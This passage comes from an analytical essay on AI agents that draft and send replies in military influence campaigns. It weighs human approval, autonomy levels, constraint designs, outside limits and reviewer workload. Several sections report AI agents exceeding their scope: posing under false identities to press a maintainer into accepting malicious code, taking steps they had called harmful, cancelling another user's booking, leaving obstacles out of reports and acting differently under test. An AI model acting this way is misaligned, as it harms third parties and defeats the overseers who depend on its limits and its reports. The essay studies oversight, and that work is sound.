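However, the score affects who must review a risk. A moderate risk needs a plan to reduce it and a supervisor's agreement, while a high risk needs the commander's review and written reasons. If the software rates the danger to the colonel's town as moderate and nobody corrects it, the commander still chooses among the three options but does not have to examine that danger. Stangle writes that the framework structures the conversation that commanders need "to say yes", but a good review also has to make it easy for them to refuse.

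The US military's campaign against China's vaccine is a hard test for Stangle's framework. Officers who scored it honestly would have rated the harm to the audience very high, and they would have had to write down why they wanted to go ahead, which might have stopped some of them. But the framework allows even an extreme-risk operation if the commander personally coordinates with all friendly parties. State Department officials, who had objected to the campaign and been overruled, could have objected during that coordination and been overruled again.

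Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that an AI's explanations should provoke critical thinking, not just persuade the user that its advice is right. Stangle partly meets this aim by asking the software to cite its sources and give reasons that people can check. He could go further by having it add the best argument against each option, or by asking the lawyer to rate the risks before seeing the machine's scores.

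### Replies to the audience

Neither design handles a live conversation well. IMPACT supports planning over days or weeks and includes nothing for writing messages. Stangle's packet is faster, but suppose the resident asks at eleven at night whether the colonel's men were in her village last month. If her question needs its own packet, she may wait until seven in the morning for an answer.

The force could approve one packet for the whole subject and have officers check each reply the AI drafts. This would follow Stangle's rule, but the force would again need enough officers to handle 3,000 questions in a night.

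Approving only the opening statement and leaving the replies to software would break the rule, and some evidence suggests it would also be unwise. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had small language models play political characters and used software to evaluate what they wrote. When the models had to answer counter-arguments, they kept more closely to their characters' ideology and produced extreme content more often. A larger model instructed to stick to confirmed facts might behave much better, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a calm opening message will be followed by calm replies.

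Prepared answers would fit Stangle's design better. The packet could include approved replies to the questions residents are most likely to ask, such as where the colonel was that day and when the technical proof will be ready. Officers could post these replies within seconds, and a person would have read every word beforehand. The list would not cover the resident's question about her village, but the packet could include a reply for such cases saying that headquarters doesn't know yet and will answer by noon, provided that somebody has been told to find out.

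## Designs in which people set limits and AI acts within them

A list of prepared answers can't cover everything a town wants to know. For the other questions, a force could have people approve a set of limits and let an AI agent write any reply within them. John Wilcox and Ryan Walters want that kind of freedom for trained officers, and three linked proposals from the US National Defense University would give software similar freedom. Elise Annett and James Giordano wrote two of them, and John Murray, a research intern at the university, joined them for the third. All three proposals are the authors' own views, not American doctrine, and the essays report no trials.

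### Five levels of autonomy

In April 2026, Annett and Giordano sorted military AI into five levels. For each level, they named a risk and the kind of human engagement the system requires.

| Level | What the system does | What people do | Main risk | Engagement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decide directly | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and check the output |
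| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes possible plans | Decide, relying on the AI | Fewer options considered, early bias | Question its assumptions and logic |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Oversee and intervene | Passive monitoring; machine action comes to seem normal | Fixed points for intervention, enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and carries out actions within a defined set of missions | Design and authorise in advance | Responsibility spread over many people | Built-in ethical constraints and accountability |
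| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Oversee strategy, away from the moment of action | Unclear attribution, escalation, confused command | Institutional control, testing before use, limits in doctrine |

In their view, the danger grows when people stop engaging, and more autonomy doesn't by itself mean more risk. They therefore want enforced reviews at level 3. An agent answering residents' comments, for example, might have to stop every half hour until an officer has read thirty of its replies.

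In the forged-video case, an officer who watches the replies and can stop them is supervising a level 3 system. If she goes to bed and the agent keeps choosing which comments to answer, the same software is now at level 4. The level depends as much on what people are doing at the time as on the program. Annett and Giordano want commanders to adjust autonomy to the mission and the risk, but they offer no test for noticing that a system has moved up a level because its supervisor stopped watching.

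Their definition of meaningful involvement is also broad. People must be able to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, "at the point of decision or through upstream design authority". Because design authority can be enough, an officer who helped write the limits in March could count as meaningfully involved in a reply the agent sends in October.

### A human decision in a faster cycle

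The proposal by Murray, Annett and Giordano starts from a well-known description of military decisions. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, divided them into a cycle of four steps: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. Their August 2026 paper, *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, argues that an audience keeps changing while the staff go through these steps, so a message may no longer suit its audience by the time it appears. If the staff take longer to get the message right, they may miss the chance to use it.

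*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a decision cycle in which machines now process information at the start and carry out orders at the end, while people stay involved throughout the middle. Staff check on the audience only between steps. The three propose that people instead supervise the whole cycle by setting the intent, the parameters and the conditions for engagement. Machines would observe, orient and act at their own pace, and would check on the audience much more often. A person would still make the decision, because the three write that handing it to a machine would be "an unacceptable exchange" of accountability for speed.

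Suppose the crowd is angry about the video at 10:00, and by 10:40 a rumour has spread that one of the detainees was a local schoolteacher. Under the present arrangement, an officer might approve a denial at 11:00 that doesn't address the rumour. With constant sampling, the software would show her the rumour and a revised draft before she decided. The software could provide this improvement without the authority to publish.

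However, the three want to keep the decision with a human to preserve accountability "for the use of force", which fits weapons better than messages, because a reply to a comment is not a use of force. Their essay is about cognitive warfare, so they presumably mean the safeguard to cover messages too, but a commander who wanted to exempt replies could argue that the wording doesn't cover them.

### Intent as constraints and weights

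Annett and Giordano call their third proposal Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm. In the version Breaking Defense published in May 2026, the commander's intent goes into the software beforehand as constraints and weights that shape everything the system does.

A constraint rules an action out, whereas a weight only makes it more or less likely. The difference matters for truthfulness. Suppose the agent scores each possible reply from 0 to 1 on how far it will calm the reader and on whether headquarters has confirmed it, with calm counting for 70 per cent of the total and confirmation for 30 per cent. A confirmed but dull reply gets 0.4 for calm and 1 for confirmation, which makes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. An unconfirmed claim that soldiers never harm detainees gets 0.9 and 0, which makes 0.63, so the agent sends the unconfirmed claim. If the commander had made confirmation a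 constraint, the agent could not have sent that claim, however calming it was. Annett and Giordano don't specify which parts of a commander's intent should be constraints and which should be weights.

They express the idea with three functions borrowed from signal processing. In each of them, *f* stands for frequency, or how often something changes.

- *A(f)* is the agent's own activity, sorted by how quickly it changes. The aim of clearing the colonel stays the same all night, so it has a low frequency. The phrasing of the replies may change every few seconds, so it has a high one.
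- *W(f)* is the weighting, which sets how strongly each kind of activity comes through.
- *S(f)* is the result, the behaviour that the system actually shows.

According to the essay, applying *W(f)* to *A(f)* produces *S(f)*. In signal processing, this normally means multiplying the two at each frequency:

*S(f) = W(f) × A(f)*

Weighting an agent's slow and fast activity works like the tone controls on a stereo, where turning down the treble leaves the bass at full strength and makes the high notes fainter. If both kinds of activity measure 10, and the weights are 1 for slow and 0.2 for fast, the results are 10 and 2. The agent then keeps to its purpose but varies its phrasing much less than it otherwise would.

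The formula makes sense under the definition of *S(f)* in the text, but the caption to the essay's diagram defines *S(f)* as "supervisory constraints", meaning the limits that people set. The two definitions cannot both be right. If *S(f)* is the limits, the formula derives them from the agent's own activity, which nobody would want. The definition in the text is therefore almost certainly the intended one, but it leaves the formula with no separate term for the supervisor. Her instructions must be part of *W(f)*, which the caption describes as contextual weighting.

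This leaves it unclear who controls *W(f)* during an operation. It is a human limit if the commander fixes it beforehand, but if the software adjusts it as conditions change, the software is loosening and tightening its own limits. The caption suggests that the software does adjust it, since influence shifts from supervisory control to autonomous response as conditions become more dynamic. In the video case, conditions are most dynamic when the crowd reaches the gate, which is also when a careless reply could do the most damage.

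The confusion would also make an inspector's job harder. She should examine what the agent posted if *S(f)* is behaviour, but if it is a set of constraints, she could check that the settings are in order without reading any posts.

A deeper problem with sorting behaviour by frequency is that frequency doesn't depend on content. A true sentence and a false one have the same frequency if the agent repeats each every ten minutes. If the agent drifts towards the unproven line over several hours, the drift is a low-frequency change, and the weighting is designed to let most low-frequency activity through. Annett and Giordano also don't name a quantity to measure, and *A(f)* has no values until someone chooses one.

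They are still developing the model and plan to add fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics in which a statement can be partly true, so that control could vary by degrees and not just pass from human to machine. In *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (September 2026), Murray, Annett and Giordano applied SYNTHComm to the US Army's planning process and gave commanders, staffs and software separate roles at each stage. Writing limits into software doesn't depend on the formula, which is best read as an illustration until somebody can put real numbers into it.

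### Limits for the forged video

The officers in the video case could write quite a few limits before midnight. Some of them would look like this:

| Limit | Possible rule for the night | What it would not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Reply only to comments under the force's own denial | Screenshots that reach the colonel's home country |
| Language | Use the local language, with a checked word for "detainee" | A correct sentence that sounds sarcastic |
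| Banned claims | Make no statement about how soldiers treat detainees | "Our men are not that kind of people" |
| Volume | At most 200 replies an hour and two to any one person | One reply that does serious damage |
| Expiry | Stop at 6 a.m. unless an officer renews permission | Replies that stay online after that |

Software can reliably count replies and check the time. It can check the audience rule just as easily if the rule limits where the agent posts, not who eventually reads the posts. The ban on claims is harder to check. A filter that searches for the word "detainee" would pass the sentence in the table, although any resident would understand what it implied. A second language model that judged the meaning of each reply would catch more violations, but it would also make mistakes.

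In a multinational force, the officers would also have to agree on whose limits apply. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) includes a scenario in which several allies bring AI systems that each follow their own country's rules. One country might forbid any mention of detainees, while another requires its soldiers to answer questions about them truthfully.

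Other limits, such as respect for people's dignity, can hardly be written down as rules. A woman might respond to the denial by writing that her brother has been missing since spring, and the agent might reply that the colonel was at a meeting in the capital. That reply would be true, polite and within every rule in the table, but it would treat her grief as a complaint to be closed. Cultural offence is similarly hard to define in a rule, because a cheerful greeting that is fine one day may be insulting the next if the town is holding a funeral.

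Honesty in context may be the hardest limit to set. It is true that the colonel was in the capital on the day of the video, but saying so would mislead the resident who asked about her village, since she will probably take it as a no. A list of approved facts doesn't prevent this, because a fact can be true and still be a misleading answer to a particular question.

An officer can instruct a language model agent to be respectful and to avoid misleading people, and a good model will often do both, but nobody could guarantee that it always will. Fuzzy logic would let the software rate a reply as 0.8 respectful, but somebody would still have to choose the minimum acceptable rating and check whether people in the town agreed with the ratings. The force needs local readers for that check, and they would have to read a sample of the replies while the agent was still working.

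### Where the human decision falls

If every reply is a small decision, the August model seems to require a person for each one. The agent goes through Boyd's whole cycle in a few seconds when it reads a comment, works out what the writer means, chooses an answer and posts it. Putting an officer at every decision would again require far more checkers than the force has. If the officer decides only on the opening denial, the replies count as part of the "act" step, and the software chooses answers to questions she has never seen. Murray and his co-authors draw one cycle with one decision in it and don't address how much that decision may cover.

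The human role in SYNTHComm differs between versions. In September 2025, Annett and Giordano wanted immediate human approval before a system designated or engaged a target, and a field supervisor who could override it in real time. They accepted that this would cause delay but argued that the delay improves judgement. In April 2026 they called for mandatory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds". By May, authority was shifting from making real-time decisions to designing the setting in which the software decides. The August version introduced the human decision point. The September 2025 version would suit an influence campaign best if choosing an audience counts as designating a target, though Annett and Giordano had weapons in mind.

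Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, offers a way to reconcile these versions by treating the positions in, on and near the loop as modes that a commander uses for different purposes. A human in the loop suits decisions that commit the force to a course of action, and a human on the loop suits work that depends on speed. In the video case, an officer would approve the denial, watch the agent's routine replies, and take over when a reply would make a new factual claim or promise.

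On this reading, people decide when they approve the limits and when the agent refers a case to them. This is probably the most workable arrangement available, but it depends on the agent referring the right cases. If the agent treats the question about the village as another question about the colonel's whereabouts, no officer hears of it. The agent has then made the most important decision of the night by judging that its reply is routine.

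A force could test that judgement in advance. Officers could collect several hundred real questions from earlier incidents, mark the ones they would want to see, and count how many of those the agent fails to pass on. They would then have to decide how many misses they could accept, which should depend on the kind of question, since missing one about a dead relative is worse than missing ten about parking.

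### Whether agents stay within limits

All three proposals assume that the software will respect the limits people set. But in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) warned that a system which does something nobody programmed or anticipated can exceed its commander's intent. They called this "insubordination by algorithm", though it can happen without defiance if an agent takes a route to its goal that nobody thought to forbid.

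AI systems exceeded their limits in tests reported in 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) and *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) summarise press reports that OpenAI shelved the model partly because it had acted beyond the scope of its tasks in internal tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a July test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one used false identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code.

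The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* puts the figure at 10 of 122 runs and rightly warns against treating it as a failure rate for products on sale, since the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. The case is still closer to influence work than most software failures are, because the agent invented false personas to change a person's mind, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A force that permitted only signed replies would have to worry that an agent might also invent personas.

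The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the institute later examined why this happened. The researchers gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a summary of its work so far, and either let it carry on or asked whether the next step would be harmful. The model would agree that the step was harmful and then take it anyway. When they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test, it attacked just as often. Less capable Anthropic models reasoned in this biased way less often. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once. The findings suggest that limits consisting of explanations may not hold, because an agent that can correctly state why an action is wrong may still take it.

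Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 conversations that users had shared publicly and found 698 incidents in which a system acted against its user's intentions or hid what it had done. Monthly incidents rose nearly fivefold over five months, while general online discussion of the subject rose 1.7-fold. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see* reports that the total has since levelled off but that serious incidents have become about seven times as frequent. People are more likely to share a conversation that went wrong, so these counts don't measure how often agents misbehave.

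ITWeb describes a software developer in Melbourne who was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent cancelled the booking of the person in first place, which the gym's software allowed. A military agent could act in a similar way. Suppose the agent in the video case has permission to delete spam and is told to reduce the anger in the comments under the denial. The question about the village is attracting furious replies. Deleting the question would reduce the anger, and the agent's permissions would allow it.

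Results for more recent models are mixed. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports on a model OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Terra stays within scope more often than GPT-5.6 Terra and is more honest about its limitations. It also did well in tests of whether hidden instructions would divert it, which matters for an agent that answers comments overnight, because opponents may have written the text it reads. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

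This last finding casts doubt on two safeguards that the National Defense University's proposals rely on. Testing before use, which level 5 requires, reveals less if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. A log of decisions is unreliable if the agent writes it and leaves out awkward parts, so the force should use separate software to record what the agent posts and deletes.

Even a very reliable agent would break some limits at this scale. If it breaks a limit in one reply out of a thousand, a night of 3,000 replies will contain about three breaches on average. If the breaches are independent, the chance of a night without any is about 5 per cent. In practice they may not be, since an agent can repeat one mistake many times.

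### Limits outside the model

SYNTHComm builds its limits into the system so that they shape its behaviour "from within". Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, argues in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that the binding check belongs outside the AI, because anyone who can feed a model text may be able to make it treat a forbidden action as permitted. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, the attackers misled a model into treating its work as part of an authorised defensive exercise. A separate program that holds the credentials for the force's accounts and never reads the residents' comments is much harder to manipulate in this way.

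Oktenli adds two rules. Before a serious action, the system should wait a fixed time for permission and abort if none arrives, and its freedom to act should depend on what is at stake. The system can then act, hand the matter to a person, hold, or abort. He is mainly concerned with strikes and other physical action, but the scheme also suits messages well. The agent could hold a reply about detainees for an officer and leave it unsent if she doesn't respond within ten minutes. Opponents could flood the channel with questions about detainees until the officer couldn't keep up, but the agent would then go silent on that subject rather than send unchecked claims.

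He also points out that external checks, like internal ones, can miss harmless steps that add up to a harmful result. Suppose the agent tells one resident that the north road is closed, another that the base gate opens at six, and a third that the colonel is returning from the capital in the morning. Each reply is true and harmless by itself, but together they give an ambusher a route and a time. A program that checks replies one at a time would pass all three, so a person or program has to read them together.

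Companies support external limits on AI more readily than they write them. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat, but only about a quarter chose explicit permissions as one of their two main controls. Although 84 per cent said they could see how their AI used data and systems, only 49 per cent could see and audit every action an agent took. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company, blames the difficulty of defining what a new agent should be allowed to do. Organisations plan to tighten the rules once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes". A military headquarters in a crisis would face the same temptation to put off stricter limits, and would also leave open who is responsible for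 limits that turn out to be wrong.

A design can combine instructions to the agent with limits enforced by an outside program. The program can enforce the audience, the volume and the expiry time even if the agent ignores its instructions. But it can do almost nothing to protect the dignity of, for example, a grieving woman to whom the agent replies. That depends on the model's own judgement or on a person who reads the reply.

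### Reactions that nobody can predict

Tyler Fleming, who spent ten years in intelligence and targeting work for US Army special forces, argues in Small Wars Journal's *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (2025) that the main uncertainty is the audience, because people respond to influence attempts in ways that planners fail to foresee. AI makes those responses arrive faster, which leaves less time to correct course. If he is right, an agent could obey every limit and still cause a disaster, because officers wrote the limits for the reactions they expected.

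His historical cases are operations that succeeded at first and then went badly wrong. American support for Afghan fighters helped push out the Soviet army but also helped create the conditions for the Taliban. Russia's long political campaign in Ukraine seemed to work until it contributed to the revolution of 2014. French forces intervened quickly and effectively in Mali in 2013, but the long campaign that followed helped end French influence across the region.

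These cases show that people predict badly, but they are weaker evidence about messages written by software, because all of them involved much more than messages and most took years to go wrong. Fleming also picked failures, so the cases can't show how often such operations backfire. They don't support requiring human approval of each message either, since human commanders approved all of these operations. They are a reason not to treat a careful list of limits as a forecast of what an operation will do.

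The best reply for supporters of limits is that they don't need a forecast. Murray and his co-authors want machines to monitor the audience continually, so that staff can notice an unexpected reaction and change course early. Fleming himself accepts that AI could speed up such corrections. Some limits also work without prediction. A cap of 200 replies an hour, or permission that expires at six o'clock, restricts the damage from a bad reply whether or not anyone foresaw the problem.

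This answers the objection fairly well for reactions that are quick and visible. If residents start mocking a phrase at 10:15, an officer can withdraw it by 10:20. It is much less useful for slow effects. Residents may decide over several months that the foreigners use machines to avoid talking to them, and checking the comments every minute will not reveal this any sooner.

Another problem, which Annett and Giordano pointed out in the first part of their April essay, is that a system's own actions can affect the data it uses to judge its success. Commanders may then believe that an operation is working because the software's figures agree with one another. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people commenting under the denial are angry (40 per cent). The agent's smooth answers annoy 300 of the angry commenters so much that they leave the channel and walk to the base. Only 100 of the remaining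 700 are angry, so the figure on the officer's screen falls to 14 per cent. More frequent sampling would only show her this apparent improvement sooner. She would get a better idea of what had happened from a sentry's count of the people at the gate.

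## When human approval amounts to control

An approval log looks the same whether an officer read an AI-written post carefully and decided that its audience should see it, or clicked "approve" because the previous sixty posts were fine.

The second officer lacks what is usually called meaningful human control. The campaign group Article 36 brought the term into the international debate about autonomous weapons in a 2014 briefing paper, and governments still have not agreed on its meaning. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares four definitions that organisations proposed between 2014 and 2017. All four require people to know enough about the situation, three also require some way to step in, and two mention time to think or act.

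Those definitions are meant for weapons. For messages, a headquarters could check five conditions: the reviewer understands the message and its audience, sees the alternatives, has enough time, can refuse without penalty, and can stop what has started. The weapons definitions leave out the conditions on alternatives and penalties, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) includes both among its remedies for weak supervision of AI agents.

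### Five conditions and one captain

In the forged-video case, suppose it is one in the morning and a captain has 200 draft replies waiting.

*Understanding.* The captain reads the local language slowly, so she relies on a machine translation. If a draft uses the word that can also mean "hostage" and the translation gives "detainee", she can't see the problem. Headquarters could test her by having her write down what a post means and how a resident might take it, then showing her answer to someone from the town. Mitchell and her co-authors also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation, because people tend to agree with whatever they see first.

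*Alternatives.* A reviewer who sees only one draft, with buttons to approve or reject it, decides whether the draft is acceptable, which is easier than deciding whether it is the best thing to say. She should also see the comment it answers, one or two other drafts, and the option of not replying. Headquarters can count how often reviewers choose something other than the machine's first suggestion. If nobody has done so in a thousand drafts, someone should check whether the drafts are excellent or the reviewers have stopped considering the alternatives.

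Software can record how long each post stays open on her screen. Mitchell and colleagues' warning signs are reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and harder cases that take no longer than easy ones.

*Refusal without penalty.* If the captain's superiors judge her by the number of replies published per hour, every refusal counts against her. She also has a reason to approve replies if the agent is carrying out her own plan. Mitchell and her co-authors would separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval, and drop targets for volume. Headquarters can check whether this condition holds by looking at what happened to the last few officers who refused something. If no one has refused, it doesn't know whether officers can do so without penalty.

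The captain needs a single command that stops the queue, the posts scheduled for the morning and any conversation the agent is having. A drill would show how many minutes pass between her command and the last post. Even a fast stop is only partial, because screenshots of earlier posts can still circulate.

DiNapoli would not require the last condition. He argues that it makes the concept too narrow and conflicts with current practice, since many states use defensive weapons that fire before anyone could intervene. His argument is a good one for a gun that must hit a mortar round within seconds. But an influence campaign lasts for days or months, and a force loses very little by keeping the means to halt it, so the condition should still apply to messages.

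### The arithmetic of a queue

Chris Stangle of Peraton claims that one person could manage ten to twenty operations with his company's platform. Suppose, for illustration, that each operation produces 50 messages a day and that a proper review takes two minutes.

- With 10 operations, the reviewer needs 10 × 50 × 2 = 1,000 minutes a day, or 16 hours 40 minutes.
- With 20 operations, she needs 20 × 50 × 2 = 2,000 minutes a day, or 33 hours 20 minutes.

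At two minutes per message, one reviewer would need more than a day to check the messages from 20 operations. If she works eight hours without a break, she has about 58 seconds per message with 10 operations and 29 seconds with 20. To give each message two minutes, the force would need three reviewers for 10 operations and five for 20.

Two minutes is also only a guess. It is plenty of time to review a post about when the base gate opens, but far too little to review a claim about what soldiers did in a village last month.

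She could work faster, but *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests that this would do more harm than letting through the odd error. It models approval of an AI agent's actions as a problem of allocating the attention of a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, sending the reviewer too many cases can make the whole system less safe. This result comes from a model, not from measurements of real reviewers, but the mechanism is familiar. A captain who has read 300 harmless thank-you notes has less attention left for the post about the detainees.

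### Batches, templates and samples

A force that can't read every message can approve larger units of work instead. The workloads below are again illustrative and assume 10 operations and 500 messages a day.

| Method | Reviewer's time | Errors it catches best | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message, 2 minutes each | 16 hours 40 minutes a day | A single bad post, if she stays alert | Posts that are harmless one by one and harmful together |
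| Batches of 10, 5 minutes each | 4 hours 10 minutes a day | Repetition, and posts that add up to something harmful | One bad post among nine similar ones |
| Templates, 5 per operation, 10 minutes each | 8 hours 20 minutes, once | Faults in the fixed wording | A wrong detail in a blank, or the right words to the wrong person |
| Random sample of 50, 2 minutes each | 1 hour 40 minutes a day | Common faults | Rare faults |

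Batches help most when their posts are alike, and software usually groups the posts. If the software files a woman's question about her missing brother under "where was the colonel?", the captain sees ten polite answers to what looks like one question. The captain could reduce this risk by reading the residents' comments next to the replies.

With a template, the captain can review the wording earlier, when there is no crowd and she can call a native speaker. But any fault she misses will appear in every message that uses the template. Templates also remove much of the reason for using a language model, since an ordinary program can fill in a time and a place. If the agent may also rewrite the sentence to suit each resident, nobody has approved the version that resident receives.

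Sampling is the cheapest method, and its weakness is easy to calculate. Assume that 5 of the 500 messages are bad and that the captain recognises every bad message she reads. The chance that a random sample of 50 misses all five is

(450 × 449 × 448 × 447 × 446) ÷ (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 0.59.

She therefore finds nothing wrong on about six days in ten. She would have to read 225 messages, which takes seven and a half hours, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the five bad messages. If 50 of the 500 were bad, her sample of 50 would miss them all less than 1 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect an agent's repeated errors, but it is unlikely to stop a single disastrous post, which a sample of this size would miss nine times in ten.

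Sampling counts as approval only if the force holds all 500 messages until she has finished. Otherwise, the 450 outside her sample go out without anyone deciding to release them. Stangle's rule that no AI-written message reaches an audience without human approval would forbid that.

The methods can be combined. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary software, recommends an explicit form of oversight for each kind of action, including messages to outsiders. A log and a later check may be enough for low-risk steps, while high-impact ones generally need a preview or a person's approval. The captain could approve a template for road closures, sample the thank-you notes, and read every reply that makes a new claim about the soldiers. The work would then fit within one shift, provided that the software sorts the replies correctly.

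### Do reviewers defer to the machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If this bias is strong, even two minutes of review per message may achieve little.

Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who received wrong information from automated cues. They followed the wrong cues more often than crews with only a paper checklist took the wrong course, and they talked to each other less before deciding. The drop in conversation matters here because an officer who works through a queue alone at night has nobody to talk to.

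Results from military samples are less uniform. In May 2025 researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify a military target in a hypothetical task, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. They compared the results with those of 702 members of the public in nine countries. According to Defense One (2026), the cadets were less than half as likely to make an automation-bias error and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. West Point's special theme that year was people and machines, so the teaching may have helped. But the cadets also differ from the public in other ways, and this comparison can't separate the causes.

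The largest military study found the opposite of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the system's reasoning reduced this aversion.

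The Australian Army Research Centre observed people making moral decisions in realistic simulations, whereas earlier studies had only used surveys. Its researchers concluded that people working with an AI system may not consider the system's data at all.

These results don't prove that soldiers make good reviewers. A reviewer who distrusts every recommendation rejects the right ones along with the wrong ones. To have control, she must be able to tell them apart, and how often she agrees with the system doesn't show whether she can. For the same reason, an explanation that makes people trust a system more helps only when the system is right.

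Studies of automation bias may disagree partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did a task from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many participants had no reason to check the AI's advice.

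This is encouraging for a trained officer who cares about the result, but less so once she reaches her 400th post and her incentives resemble those of an online worker paid by the item. The Israeli participants were also most wary when the possible harm was obvious. The possible harm in a friendly reply to a resident is not obvious, so reviewers will probably be less careful with it.

### People who supervise agents

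In the targeting experiments, people judged one recommendation at a time, but an influence agent produces a stream of actions. The best recent comparison of ways to supervise such a stream comes from civilian research. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies by having 48 people supervise an AI agent working on live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved.

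The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions people encountered more reliably than whether they corrected them. With plan-based strategies, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people's ability to intervene when one occurred in plain view did not improve as much. Successful intervention depended partly on whether the risky moment appeared to need a decision.

For a headquarters, this finding favours settling the plan with the agent before midnight over adding a second person to watch the screen at 3 a.m. It is also a reason to mark the reply about the missing brother in red. But Chen and colleagues studied a small group doing web tasks, so a military trial is still needed, and the finding should guide it.

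Better displays may help less than their users think. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of showing an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A commander who asked those reviewers how well they were doing would get an overly positive answer.

Interviews show how people ration their attention when overseeing AI agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar and Passi spoke to 17 experienced software developers, who set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it live and reviewed its work afterwards. Their oversight began well before there was anything to approve. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skip the reasoning an agent displays because it takes too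 long or contains too much. One said that following it closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

The same happens with text that an agent writes on someone's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents represent their users in public discussion. Most users never corrected what their agent said for them. The data cover only 13 people and 48 actions over 22 days, and an email reminder prompted some of those actions. Still, these users had a personal reason to check, since the opinions appeared as theirs, and an officer who approves posts for a foreign town has less reason to.

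Mitchell and her co-authors think the problem grows with time, because people who supervise automation do less of the underlying work and lose the skill they would need to correct it. Theirs is a position paper that draws mostly on studies of other kinds of automation, and nobody has followed military reviewers of AI-written messages for a year to see whether they lose that skill. A force could guard against this with little effort by having reviewers write some replies themselves every week.

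### A persuasive post in a foreign language

Some of these findings should carry over to influence work. Tired people miss things whatever they are reading, and a reviewer without time to read an agent's reasoning about code won't have time to read its reasoning about a village either. Agreeing on a plan first probably helps here too, because its advantage doesn't depend on the subject.

The error rates measured in these studies do not apply to people reviewing posts in a foreign language, because none of the studies tested that task. A developer can also run a program to see if it works, and a participant in a targeting experiment can be right or wrong about the target. There is no comparable test for a post, which can be accurate, grammatical and legal and still insult the people who read it.

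The closest evidence comes from *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who monitored an AI assistant's chats. The tutors found the work repetitive and wanted software to group similar chats so that they could comment once per group. The study also points to a more basic difficulty in measuring how well people detect errors. Somebody must first decide what counts as an error, and for judgements about values, people have to choose that standard because they can't discover it. Two officers may both understand the sentence "the colonel was in the capital" and still disagree about whether it is a fair answer to a question about a village. The force should settle such cases before it needs the answer.

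Persuasive text may also persuade its reviewer. In the conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that language models can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. It adds that human interaction, unlike physical systems, has no accurate models on which to base predictions. So if the agent writes a fluent draft and then a fluent note on why residents will welcome it, the captain may have no independent way to check either. A native speaker who reviews the draft without seeing the note would be a better check than giving the captain more time with both.

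### The case against "human in the loop"

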